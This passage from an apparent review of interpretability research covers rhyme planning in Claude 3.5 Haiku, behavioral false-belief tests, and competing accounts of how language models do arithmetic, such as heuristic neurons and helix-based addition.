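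This objection is strongest against labels that rest on appearance alone. If covering the snouts in dog photographs stopped the neuron from activating, and ablating it made the network mistake dogs for other animals, the label would have much better support. Even then, the neuron might respond to a texture that snouts share with other things. Cappelen and Dever accept that internal findings could support conclusions about thought when combined with further philosophical argument. Friedman and Duede expect internal methods to produce important results, but not to provide the largest part of the explanation.

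### Planning a rhyme

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It might have written the second line word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end, or chosen the rhyme first and written toward it. The couplet does not show which. Maar and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the Plan?* that fairly simple programs have written acceptable verse, so rhyming well does not require much planning.

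In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a simplified substitute for parts of the model. The substitute imitates what those parts do with far fewer units active at a time, which makes the units, called features, easier to interpret. The researchers then traced how the features influence one another. A feature for "rabbit" was active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. It made the model more likely to end the second line with "rabbit" and influenced the words leading up to it. When the researchers suppressed the feature, "rabbit" became an unlikely ending.

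The blogger ht0324 remarks in a review of the paper that the word "carrot" may have favored "rabbit" over the rival rhyme "habit", since it is associated with rabbits. That would explain why the model picked this rhyme, but not how a rhyme shapes the whole line. Maar and colleagues found the same kind of influence in other models, some with only a billion parameters. They added a vector to a model's activity at the end of the first line, which changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

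It is harder to say whether such a feature amounts to an intention. In *Intention-like representations in language models?*, Williams compares it with five properties that philosophers associate with intentions. An intention directs behavior toward a goal, can concern the distant future, can leave details open, involves commitment, and constrains further planning. Williams finds good evidence for some of these. For instance, the feature concerns a word several steps ahead and shapes the words leading up to it.

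The comparison with human intentions is weakest on commitment. Someone who intends to meet a friend for lunch has settled the matter and does not also intend to leave town that day. But rhymes the model does not end up using still influence the line it writes. Friedman and Duede illustrate this with a model that has settled on "hat" but writes a line that would also suit "cat". Williams therefore concludes that these representations resemble human intentions in some respects but not in others.

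Friedman and Duede reply that people who are committed to a plan also keep a backup. Someone who has decided on a picnic may choose a park with a café nearby in case it rains. The backup affects how they carry out the plan, but they have still decided on the picnic. On this reading, the influence of "cat" is not evidence against a commitment to "hat".

The traced circuit fits both readings, which supports Friedman and Duede's claim that findings about isolated representations are hard to interpret. Reading more of the model's poems would not distinguish between the two readings either, but a combined experiment might. If "cat" is a backup, the line should end in "cat" when researchers suppress "hat" halfway through, and rarely otherwise. If the model has not settled on a rhyme, small changes to the wording should often change the ending even when researchers do not suppress "hat".

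### What careful behavioral tests can show

Friedman and Duede want researchers to use severe tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis about it were false. They treat conversation as a language model's natural environment and propose varying the instructions, the kind of prompt, the available tools and the earlier conversation. In one experiment they cite, Geng and colleagues asked models for their views on issues such as banning single-use plastics, and had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models debated or read about the topic, both their stated views and their choices shifted.

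That matters to anyone who relies on a model in long conversations, and Friedman and Duede stress that it holds whether or not the model believes anything. It therefore does not show whether the model has beliefs or acceptances.

Other behavioral studies do reveal something about how a model reaches its answers. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2025) examined why models fail when the container in a false-belief story is transparent. In a typical item, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labeled "jam". She reads the label and is delighted, and the model has to say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. The answer is "ice cream", because she can see what is in the container.

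The researchers' method, SCALPEL, makes one small edit at a time, each spelling out an inference the model may have missed. They tested two OpenAI models from 2023, which are far weaker than current ones, on 14 stories with 20 attempts at each version.

| Version of the story | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with "transparent" | 22% | 20% |
| "See-through" instead of "transparent" | 19% | 20% |
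| Adds that anyone can see inside | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| Anna looks at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| Anna looks and recognizes what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| Anna looks and recognizes what the label says | not tested | 27% |
| Anna looks and visualizes what is inside | not tested | 56% |

Explaining transparency did not help, so ignorance about transparent materials is probably not the main cause of the failures. Stating that Anna recognizes the contents helped most. Pi and colleagues added the last two versions to test other explanations for this improvement. The sentence about the label is about as long as the sentence about the contents and puts the same distance between the first mention of the label and the question, but it helped much less. The version with "visualizes" also mentions a mental state, but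 it produced only part of the improvement.

These edits locate the failure more precisely than an overall score could, but they are weaker evidence that GPT-4 reasons about beliefs once it is given the missing step. In every transparent version, the right answer is what the container really holds, so the edit could work by drawing attention to the contents. The "visualizes" version also draws attention to them, and it raised GPT-4's score to 56 percent. The other 34 points depend on the word "recognizes", which comes close to stating what Anna knows.

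A larger study used open-weight models to ask how much of human performance a system could learn from language alone. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 models from five families on 12 stories. In one of them, David leaves wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge. The researchers varied four things:

- whether David is present when Marta moves the wine;
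- whether the last sentence begins "David thinks the wine is in the" or describes where he looks for it;
- which location the story mentions first;
- which location it mentions last before the final sentence.

This gives 16 versions of each story and 192 passages in all. Every passage mentions both locations twice. A model that simply picks the most recent location, or the most frequent one, therefore gains nothing. For each passage the researchers computed

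`log odds = log p(original location) − log p(new location)`

A positive value means that the model favors the garage, which is correct only if David did not see the move.

After correction for multiple tests, 14 of the 41 models responded to whether the character had seen the move. The average accuracy was 56.4 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and the best models reached 74.5 percent. The 613 human participants, who each read one passage, scored 82.7 percent. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. Yet in a supplementary test of seven larger models, most with about 70 billion parameters, the best score was 73.4 percent, slightly below the best score for a model with 13 billion parameters.

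Both people and models also chose the original location more often when the final sentence used "thinks" than when it used "looks for", perhaps because writers tend to use "thinks" when a claim is doubtful or false. The size of this effect in people was near the middle of the range for models, so people could in principle have learned it from language. But the effect of what the character had seen was larger in people than in any of the 41 models.

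The result for "thinks" also shows why the controls matter. If the researchers had used only false-belief stories ending in "thinks", this verbal habit would have raised the models' scores and might have been mistaken for an understanding of belief. The stories in which David sees the move expose the habit, because it produces errors there.

The study does not show how the better models get their answers. Trott and colleagues say the models may use shortcuts, and suggest looking for circuits that handle many different stories. They also left out the strongest closed models. Even severe tests can rule out only the other ways of reaching an answer that researchers have thought of.

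### Testing context-dependence from the inside

Defenders of internal methods can reply that interventions can test dependence on context. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues used prompts containing pairs such as "arrive: depart" and "small: big", after which a model answers "common" with "rare". They extracted a vector representing the task from the activity of certain attention heads during such prompts. When they inserted this vector while the model was processing "common" with no examples, the model still produced "rare". This method let them check whether the representation has the same effect in a new context.

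Researchers could study belief and acceptance in a similar way. Suppose a model that has read a forecast of dry weather recommends a picnic in one trial but advises against repairing electrical equipment outdoors in another. The advice alone fits two explanations. The model may treat rain as more likely when considering the repair, which would suggest an acceptance that varies with the stakes, or it may keep the same estimate and require more certainty before a dangerous job.

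To distinguish the two possibilities, researchers could locate the activity that represents the forecast, compare it across the two requests, and copy it from the picnic prompt into the repair prompt. If the model then recommends the repair, its representation of the weather probably varied with the stakes. Researchers would also have to check that they had not copied information about the stakes along with the forecast. A new forecast should change the representation in both cases.

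This answers the claim that internal methods cannot detect the difference, but it also supports much of Friedman and Duede's argument, since the experiment depends on choosing the right situations to compare. They describe designing suitable data as a research task and do not claim that it is impossible. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* already combines varied environments with internal analysis to study an agent's goals.

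Three disagreements remain. The first is whether a successful intervention identifies one mechanism, or whether several incompatible accounts would pass the same test. The second is whether the steps a network carries out amount to adding, believing or intending, which people can dispute even when they agree on every step. The third is whether a mechanism found on some prompts in a small open model also operates on other prompts and in the strongest systems.

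## Arithmetic as many small rules

Arithmetic is a convenient test of whether interventions can identify a mechanism, because nobody disputes the right answers and the possible methods are familiar. In October 2024 Nikankin and colleagues looked inside four open-weight models and concluded that they answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =" by combining many simple rules, which the researchers call a "bag of heuristics." Each rule is tied to a pattern in the input, and the rules' small contributions add up to an answer. On this account, the models have neither memorized the answers nor learned a procedure that works for any two numbers. Later studies of arithmetic in language models often extend or dispute this conclusion.

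### From the prompt to the answer

The four models were Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, and two older, much weaker ones, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. None had received extra training in arithmetic. All four read whole numbers as single tokens, though Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J do so only up to 520. The researchers used numbers from 0 to 300 and only problems whose answers also fit into one token, so a model has to produce the entire answer in one step rather than digit by digit.

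Activation patching gave the researchers a fairly clear picture of how Llama 3 8B, the model they studied most closely, does arithmetic. In the first layer, the MLP adds information about each number at that number's own position. One neuron there responds to numbers above 100, another to numbers near 17 or 170, and another to numbers that end in 8. Attention heads then copy this information to the equals sign. One head copies from the first number, one from the minus sign and one from the second number. To check that these heads carry nothing else, the researchers blocked information from earlier positions from reaching the positions the heads read. Performance did not suffer, so the two numbers apparently first come together at the equals sign.

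The MLPs in the second half of the network then do most of the remaining computation. Linear probes could read the answer accurately only at the final position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onward. The circuit's faithfulness averages 0.96 across the four operations, ranging from 0.90 for multiplication to 0.98 for subtraction. Multiplication needed 20 attention heads, while the other three operations needed six each.

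The researchers then patched individual neurons. About 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5 percent, were enough to keep faithfulness high, for a total of about 3,200 neurons per operation over 16 layers. About 45 percent of the neurons that matter for one operation are unique to it, so the researchers treated addition, subtraction, multiplication and division as four separate circuits at this level.

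### What single neurons respond to

The researchers plotted a neuron's activation for every pair of numbers on a grid, with one number on each axis, to see when the neuron is active. Many of these grids show recognizable bands, stripes or checks. To see what the neuron adds, they compared its fixed vector with the model's vocabulary and listed the numbers whose logits it raises most.

One neuron in layer 24, for instance, is active in subtraction problems whose result lies between 150 and 180. Another, in layer 29, is active when the result is a multiple of 8, and the numbers it favors most include 192, 384, 288 and 576. A neuron used in multiplication is active when the result is a multiple of 13.

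The researchers sorted such rules into five types. Four concern a range of values, a remainder after division, a pattern of digits, or two identical numbers. The fifth occurs only in division, where some neurons favor a small set of unrelated results, such as 1, 2, 7 and 8. The researchers call a rule direct when it depends on both numbers and the neuron makes the matching answers more likely. An indirect rule depends on only one of the numbers, and the neuron often passes on information that later layers use.

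A program then matched neurons to rules. Suppose *k* problems satisfy a rule. The program lists the *k* problems on which the neuron is most active (for direct rules, those where it does most to raise the correct answer) and computes

`score = problems that satisfy the rule and are on the neuron's list / k`

A neuron counts as following a rule if it scores at least 0.6. By this standard, 91 percent of the 3,200 neurons follow at least one rule.

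That standard is much stricter for some rules than for others. Only about 9 percent of the subtraction problems have a result between 150 and 180, so a neuron is very unlikely to score 0.6 on that rule by accident. But the first number is even in about half of the problems, so a neuron that ignores whether it is odd or even would score about 0.5 on the rule "first number is even". The researchers had no list of correct labels, and chose the threshold by estimating the false matches by hand. The 91 percent figure is therefore weak evidence until someone shows that the labels predict what happens when neurons are removed.

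### How small boosts add up

For "226 − 68 =", the paper's main illustration shows three of the rules that apply: the result is between 150 and 180, it ends in 8, and the second number leaves a remainder between 5 and 25 when divided by 50 (68 leaves 18). None of these rules identifies the answer, 158, on its own.

Such rules can still produce the right answer. Suppose three direct rules apply, and each adds 1 to the logit of every number that fits it. The third rule is that the tens digit of the result is 5.

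| Possible answer | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Tens digit is 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 155 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 258 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every wrong answer fails at least one rule, so 158 gets the highest logit. A lead of *d* in logits makes a token *e^d* times as probable as another. With a lead of 1, 158 is only about 2.7 times as probable as 168. If ten neurons implemented each rule, the lead would be 10 and 158 would be about 22,000 times as probable. Many weak, imprecise rules can thus give a confident and exact answer, and the model can lose a few of them without changing its answer.

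### Removing the rules

Nikankin and colleagues tested the labels by ablation. For each rule, they took 100 problems that satisfy it and 100 that don't, all of which the model had solved. They set every neuron labeled with that rule to zero. The table shows the average accuracy afterward.

| Operation | Problems that satisfy the removed rule | Other problems |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 56% | 86% |
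| Subtraction | 64% | 88% |
| Multiplication | 80% | 89% |
| Division | 78% | 91% |

If the labels are right, problems that satisfy the rule should lose more accuracy than problems that don't, and they did for every operation. The paper reports that accuracy on the problems that satisfy the rule fell by an average of 29 points from 95 percent, although the averages in the table imply a drop closer to 25 points. The labels are much more informative for addition, where the two groups differ by 30 points, than for multiplication, where they differ by nine.

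The researchers say accuracy did not collapse because some neurons stay inactive on problems that their rule should cover, and because every problem satisfies several unrelated rules, so the remaining neurons still favor the right answer.

In a second test, they used a problem, such as "226 − 68 =", and its answer to work out which rules should apply. They then compared the effect of removing the neurons that best fit those rules with the effect of removing equally many neurons whose rules did not apply. Removing the matching neurons hurt performance far more in both the 8B and 70B models. Researchers can therefore use the labels to predict, from the numbers in a problem, which neurons the model needs to solve it.

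This result supports the account, but a different description of the same neurons could make the same predictions. A neuron that is inactive on a problem contributes nothing to the answer, so setting it to zero cannot hurt the model's performance, however the model subtracts. The comparison confirms that the labels track when neurons are active and that the active ones matter.

### Where wrong answers come from

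Llama 3 8B solved 97 percent of the additions but only 84 percent of the multiplications. The researchers considered that its errors might occur because too few rules applied to some problems, or because the rules that applied contributed too little to the right answer. To compare these explanations, they sampled 50 problems that the model had solved and 50 that it had not.

The failed problems had slightly more matching neurons on average than the solved ones, which counts against the first explanation. The total boost to the correct answer was slightly lower for the failed problems, so the researchers attribute errors mainly to weak boosts. The evidence for this is modest, because the difference was small and a correct answer that loses to a wrong one will usually have received less support, whatever the reason. The result also doesn't show why the boosts are weak on some problems. A neuron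 may fail to respond when it should, or respond but boost the right number too little.

### How the rules develop during training

The small network that Nanda and colleagues studied memorized before it generalized. Nikankin and colleagues investigated whether a language model also replaces one arithmetic mechanism with another during training. They examined checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000, the first checkpoint with good arithmetic performance, to the final step, 143,000.

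The rules accumulated gradually during training, as a growing share of the neurons that follow a given rule in the final model came to follow it. At each stage, these neurons accounted for an average of 79 percent of what all the rule-following neurons contributed to performance. Other rules came and went but mattered less. At every stage, removing 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero. The researchers see no sign of one mechanism replacing another, and on their project page they call a separate, algorithm-based mechanism unlikely.

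Pythia-6.9B is poor at arithmetic. At the end of training it solved only 30 percent of the additions and 4 percent of the subtractions. Its 75 percent in division is inflated because the answer to half of those problems is 0. The ablations used only problems that the model had solved, and they cannot show whether a stronger model would develop a more general method after a longer period of relying on rules. They also do not cover the stage before step 23,000, when the model may have started by memorizing.

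### Between a lookup table and the schoolbook method

A lookup table would need a separate entry for every problem. There are 45,451 subtraction problems with numbers from 0 to 300 and no negative result, and 4,216 of them have a result between 150 and 180. A neuron that follows that rule contributes to all 4,216, including problems whose two numbers may never have appeared together in the training text. The answer to each problem depends on many neurons.

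The schoolbook method also differs in that each step depends on the one before it. A child subtracting 68 from 226 starts on the right. Since 6 is less than 8, the child borrows a ten and writes 16 − 8 = 8. That leaves 1 in the tens column, so the child borrows again and writes 11 − 6 = 5, and the remaining hundred gives 1. The same few steps work for numbers of any length. In Llama 3 8B, most of the rules contribute in parallel, no neuron relies on the result of a borrowing step, and nothing guarantees that the contributions add up correctly for every pair of numbers. The researchers therefore place the mechanism between memorization and an algorithm. Whether a model that works this way has the capacity to subtract depends partly on what counts as a capacity.

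The word "bag" fits the last step better than the earlier ones. Indirect rules feed later layers, so the order of the neurons matters somewhat. More importantly, a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 must already combine the two numbers, which amounts to a rough subtraction. The list of rules describes which combinations each neuron picks out, but not how the network computes them. Other researchers describe the same arithmetic with waves or rotations, which may explain that step. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use wave-like features for addition but consider them only part of the mechanism.

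### Rules chosen by people, numbers read whole

The researchers name two main limits of their study. They defined the rule types themselves after looking at the grids, so they could find only patterns that people recognize. The 9 percent of important neurons that fit no rule may follow patterns that nobody has named. Looking for familiar patterns could also have led them to split one unfamiliar pattern into several familiar ones.

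A later study, *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), reduces this problem by starting from the task. It specified several candidate explanations in advance, including the correct rule for comparing quantities, then measured how well each predicted the model's answers and how well each matched the network under interchange interventions. This allows a shortcut to be compared directly with the correct rule, which sorting neurons by their activation patterns does not. People still have to propose the explanations, but all of them are tested in the same way.

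The other limit is that all four models read numbers as whole tokens, whereas the schoolbook method depends on separating the digits. To answer "445 + 156 =", a model that reads and writes single digits first has to produce only the 6 of 601. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) reports that, at that point, probes on two such models, Gemma and Mistral, could read the hundreds digit of a result well and the tens digit less well. Their accuracy on the last digit stayed below 0.24 in every layer. In Llama 3, which has to produce all three digits at once, probes could read all of them.

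The paper's hypothesis is that single-digit models look ahead by one digit to see whether it will produce a carry. That is not enough for 445 + 156, because the tens digits add up to 9, so whether a carry reaches the hundreds depends on the last digits. A model that looks only one digit ahead has to guess whether the answer starts with 5 or 6. Looking one digit ahead is also a shortcut, but it is more like a shortened version of the schoolbook method than a collection of unrelated rules.

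*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) also supports a digit-by-digit picture. In Gemma 2 9B, it finds one dominant circuit for the digit the model is about to write and a smaller one that may determine whether there is a carry. It also describes circuits for separate digit positions in models that read numbers whole, so the way a model splits up numbers cannot be the only reason researchers reach different conclusions. The two accounts may partly overlap, since a rule such as "the result ends in 8" concerns a single digit. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) compares them and concludes that a unified explanation is still missing.

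### The same problems in words and code

All of these experiments used bare expressions such as "226 − 68 =". Models often solve a problem in one wording and fail when the wording changes. They may use different circuits for different wordings, or they may use the same circuit, which sometimes ends up in the wrong state. To decide between these explanations, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, July 2026) posed the same calculations as expressions, Python code and word problems to Llama 3 8B and two smaller models, Llama 3.2 3B and 1B.

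The choice of format had a large effect on multiplication:

| Model | Expression | Python code | Word problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 21% | 73% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65% | 90% | 49% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 97% | 65% |

The smallest model solves nearly three quarters of the 2,520 problems in code, but testing it only on the same problems as expressions would wrongly suggest that it can barely multiply.

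To look for the cause, the researchers ranked neurons separately for each of the three formats, using a quick estimate first and then exact patching for the best candidates. They kept the neurons that ranked high in all three. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and shrank as they included more, so the formats share their most important neurons. In Llama 3 8B, the shared set had 733 to 803 neurons, depending on the operation.

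Two ablations tested whether this shared set matters. When the researchers left only the shared neurons active in the later MLPs, faithfulness on addition and subtraction came close to that of the full model. When they switched off only the shared neurons, faithfulness fell quickly, whereas switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect. They left the attention heads and early layers intact in both tests, so the results concern only the late stage, where the model forms its answer.

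The shared neurons also follow similar rules in each format. In Llama 3 8B, 54 percent of those used for addition received exactly the same set of rule types in all three formats, as did 20 to 25 percent of those used for each of the other operations. These shares are far above what randomly shuffled labels would have produced, which is about 5 percent for addition and at most 2.4 percent for the others. But most shared neurons gained or lost at least one type when the format changed, which suggests that either their behavior or the labels are less stable than "form-invariant" implies.

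In the most striking experiment, the researchers looked for pairs of numbers that a model handled correctly in code or in a word problem but got wrong as a bare expression, and used up to 600 pairs for each comparison. They copied the activity of the shared neurons at the final position from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97 percent of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85 percent in multiplication. In division, copying from word problems corrected about 90 percent, while copying from code gave more variable results that got worse when the researchers copied more neurons.

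Naganna and colleagues describe two controls for this experiment. One copies the activity of randomly chosen neurons, and it corrected almost nothing, so the effect depends on the shared neurons. The other uses a mismatched donor, a successful run with different numbers. They give no outcome for this second control in their discussion of the results, although it matters more for the interpretation. If activity from a run that solved 90 + 45 helped a model solve 120 + 31, the transfer would be restoring some general readiness for arithmetic. If the model answered 135 instead, the transfer would be copying the donor's answer.

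The second outcome seems more likely, because these neurons produce the answer. When the donor has just solved the same problem, its late neurons already favor the right number, and copying them may produce that number whatever caused the failure. The failed run might have gone wrong much earlier, for instance by passing on the wrong information about one of the numbers. The repair therefore shows that the late neurons represent answers in much the same way in all three formats, but not that the formats share the earlier steps. Naganna and colleagues cite a study in which a circuit that combines the two numbers in bare expressions failed on word problems and code. To find out where a failed run goes wrong, researchers would have to transfer activity from earlier layers, before the answer has formed.

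## The same arithmetic described as rotation

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) appeared about three months after Nikankin and colleagues' paper and proposed that largely the same models add using a single algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J solved 80.5 percent, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 percent and Llama 98 percent. In their account, a model represents each number as positions on several circles and adds the numbers by adding angles. If that is right, neurons that look like a bag of rules when examined one at a time may together carry out a general procedure.

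### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark started with how GPT-J represents single numbers after its first layer. One part of the activity rises steadily from 0 to 99, while other parts repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. They describe the whole pattern as a mix of nine values, which are the number *a* itself and a pair of waves for each of four periods *T*:

`cos(360° × a/T) and sin(360° × a/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100`

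Each pair of waves places the number on a circle, and increasing the number by *T* moves it once around. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, the shape of a coil spring, and the researchers call the full pattern a helix. They chose the period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10.

Circles are useful because they turn adding numbers into adding angles. On the circle of period 10, each step is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. Their sum is 432 degrees, a full turn plus 72 degrees, which is the position of 2, the last digit of 12. This circle gives only the last digit. The circle of period 100, where each step is 3.6 degrees, gives both digits, because 25.2 + 18 = 43.2 degrees, the position of 12.

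The large circle could identify any answer below 100 on its own, but neighboring numbers are so close together on it that a small error would change the answer. A straight line has the same weakness. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's numbers almost perfectly, but adding along this line gave the right answer less than 20 percent of the time for sums below 100. GPT-J itself gets more than 80 percent of these sums right. The small circles separate neighbors much better.

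To see how the circles work together, suppose that each one gives a possible answer a score equal to the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. For 7 + 5, the scores are:

| Possible answer | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 13 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 17 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 22 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |

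The number most easily confused with 12 is 22, because the two differ only in their position on the largest circle. GPT-J's mistakes fit this pattern. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7 percent are ten too low and 27.9 percent are ten too high. Answers that are ten too low are not more common when the last digits add up to ten or more, as we would expect if the model were forgetting to carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore suspect that the model goes wrong when it reads the answer off the helix.

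### Evidence for the Clock algorithm

To test whether the model uses the helix, the researchers patched the position of the first number. They inserted only the activity that the helix formula predicts for that number and measured how much this raised the logit of the right answer. For comparison, they inserted the full recorded activity and, separately, a generic fit with nine values, which keeps the directions in which the activity varies most, whatever they represent. The table gives the best result across layers for six tasks.

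| Task | Full activity | Generic fit | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| Remainder of a divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

The helix recovers 86 percent of the effect of the full activity, compared with 73 percent for the generic fit. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula is not so flexible that it would fit any data. But the helix does worse than the generic fit on the last three tasks. Even on "x − a = 0", where the answer is *a*, it recovers only 68 percent. The model's representation of a number therefore contains more than the helix, and other tasks use some of what the helix leaves out.

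Kantamneni and Tegmark call the full procedure the Clock algorithm. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, it has four steps:

1. The model represents each number as a helix at that number's own position.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 read this helix and raise the logit of the answer.

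The evidence for the third step is that the formula for the sum's helix, with only nine values, can replace the activity at the last position. In some layers it does so better than a generic fit with 27 values. About 1 percent of GPT-J's neurons were enough to solve 80 percent of the problems, and replacing the inputs to these neurons with fitted waves preserved roughly three quarters of the performance.

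However, they could not find where the model adds the two angles, the operation that gives the Clock algorithm its name. Adding angles requires multiplying waves, as in cos(a + b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b). They did show that the helices for the two numbers go in and the helix for the sum comes out. The sum's helix had less influence in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, so they suggested that the Clock may be one of several methods that run together.

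### Clock and Pizza

The idea comes from Nanda and colleagues' study of a small network that learned to add with a remainder and represented numbers as rotations. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong and colleagues (2023) named this method the Clock and reported that some small networks use a different one, the Pizza. A Pizza network adds the two points on the circle as arrows, rather than adding their angles, and gets an arrow that points halfway between them. For 7 and 5 on the circle of period 10, this arrow points to 216 degrees, and later parts of the network double the angle to 432, which is again 72 degrees.

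The two methods give the same answer here but differ when the numbers lie far apart on the circle. The arrows for 7 and 2 point in opposite directions and cancel, so a Pizza network has to rely on its other circles. A Clock network should work equally well for all pairs. Zhong and colleagues used this difference to sort networks into the two types.

Later work undermined the distinction. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, trained 703 networks of each of four designs to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. The designs that supposedly learn Clocks and Pizzas both developed nearly the same representation, the one associated with the Pizza. The researchers also examined one network of each type trained by Zhong and colleagues, and found that the supposed Clock responded most strongly to numbers that lie close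 together, as a Pizza does. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in the first layer of such networks.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both types more abstractly, as a rough version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows that a few remainders can identify a number. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. In one of the networks, a group of neurons raises the scores of answers about four apart, and other groups do the same for answers with other spacings, so the right answer gets the highest total. A network that rotates numbers can therefore also be described as combining rough rules.

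In a language model, finding a helix for the sum does not establish the Clock, because the model could also reach the same angle by averaging and doubling. Networks also don't have to use circles to add. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that networks trained only on addition reliably developed circles when answers spanned several tokens, because each token is then the remainder of a sum after division by 1,000. When the whole answer fit into one token, the representation depended on the training method. The three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied write their sums as one token, so the task alone did not force them to use rotation.

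### Rough size and last digit

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, approached addition without assuming circles. They used the method that revealed planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For "36 + 59", they traced two parallel paths. One handles rough size: features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The other handles the last digit: a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. (Asked how it got this answer, the model describes carrying the one.)

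The paths are partly independent. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features for the rough size of the two numbers, the estimate of the sum changed but the last-digit path did not. When they suppressed the feature for 6 and 9, the model spread its answers over a range of about five numbers. They also found that feature active outside arithmetic problems, in a list of references where the model had to give the year of volume 36 of a journal whose volumes count up from 1959. When they replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998.

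Ameisen and colleagues see both earlier accounts in their results. Many features are rules of the kind Nikankin and colleagues described, and almost none represent the complete answer until the last layers. The two paths also resemble a division of labor between large and small circles. But some important features, such as one for numbers that start with 95, cannot be described as waves of a few periods.

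However, the method may be biased toward finding rules. Because it is designed to find features that are rarely active, it will tend to split a smooth circle into separate pieces, one for each last digit. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation, and that some of the less important ones may be by-products of periodic representations.

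### An adding module in Llama

The most detailed link between neurons and circles comes from calendar questions. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February. It does this even though it represents the months on a circle of twelve, where it could find the answer by moving August half a turn.

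The evidence comes from patching activity in both directions between sums and questions about months. Activity from "6 + 8 =" made the model answer a question about months with "February", and activity from the question about August made it answer an unrelated sum with "14". Patching from months to sums worked in just over 60 percent of cases, counting those where the model answered 114 instead of 14. That error would be expected if the largest period of the model's circles is 100, because 14 and 114 then fall at the same point.

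Patching also revealed correct sums behind some wrong answers. The model fails on questions such as "twenty months after October", but when the researchers moved its activity from such questions into an addition problem, it gave the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63 percent of cases. In those cases it could add the numbers but failed to convert the sum into a month. A test that scored only the months would have underestimated its ability to add.

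The model represents months on a circle of twelve but does not use that circle to add. At the last position, where the model combines the two numbers, the answer had begun to form after layer 18, but the researchers could not reliably detect the circle there until layers 22 to 25.

Feucht and colleagues found that layer 18's contribution to addition comes mostly from 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of the layer's total. Ablating them reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 percent, while ablating all the layer's other neurons reduced it only to 86 percent. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron responds to a pattern in the inputs, much like a rule, and adds an arrow to one circle. The arrows in a group add up to an arrow that points to the sum. One neuron, for example, responds when the sum is odd and another when it is even. Without these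 two, the model more often gives a number next to the right answer.

Some of these neurons may also supply the missing multiplication. In Llama, a neuron computes two values from its input and multiplies them. On calendar questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons compute one value mainly from the month, day or hour and the other from the number to add. Adding angles requires this kind of product. But on ordinary sums, both values depend on both numbers in all 28 neurons, so this explanation is not yet established for addition.

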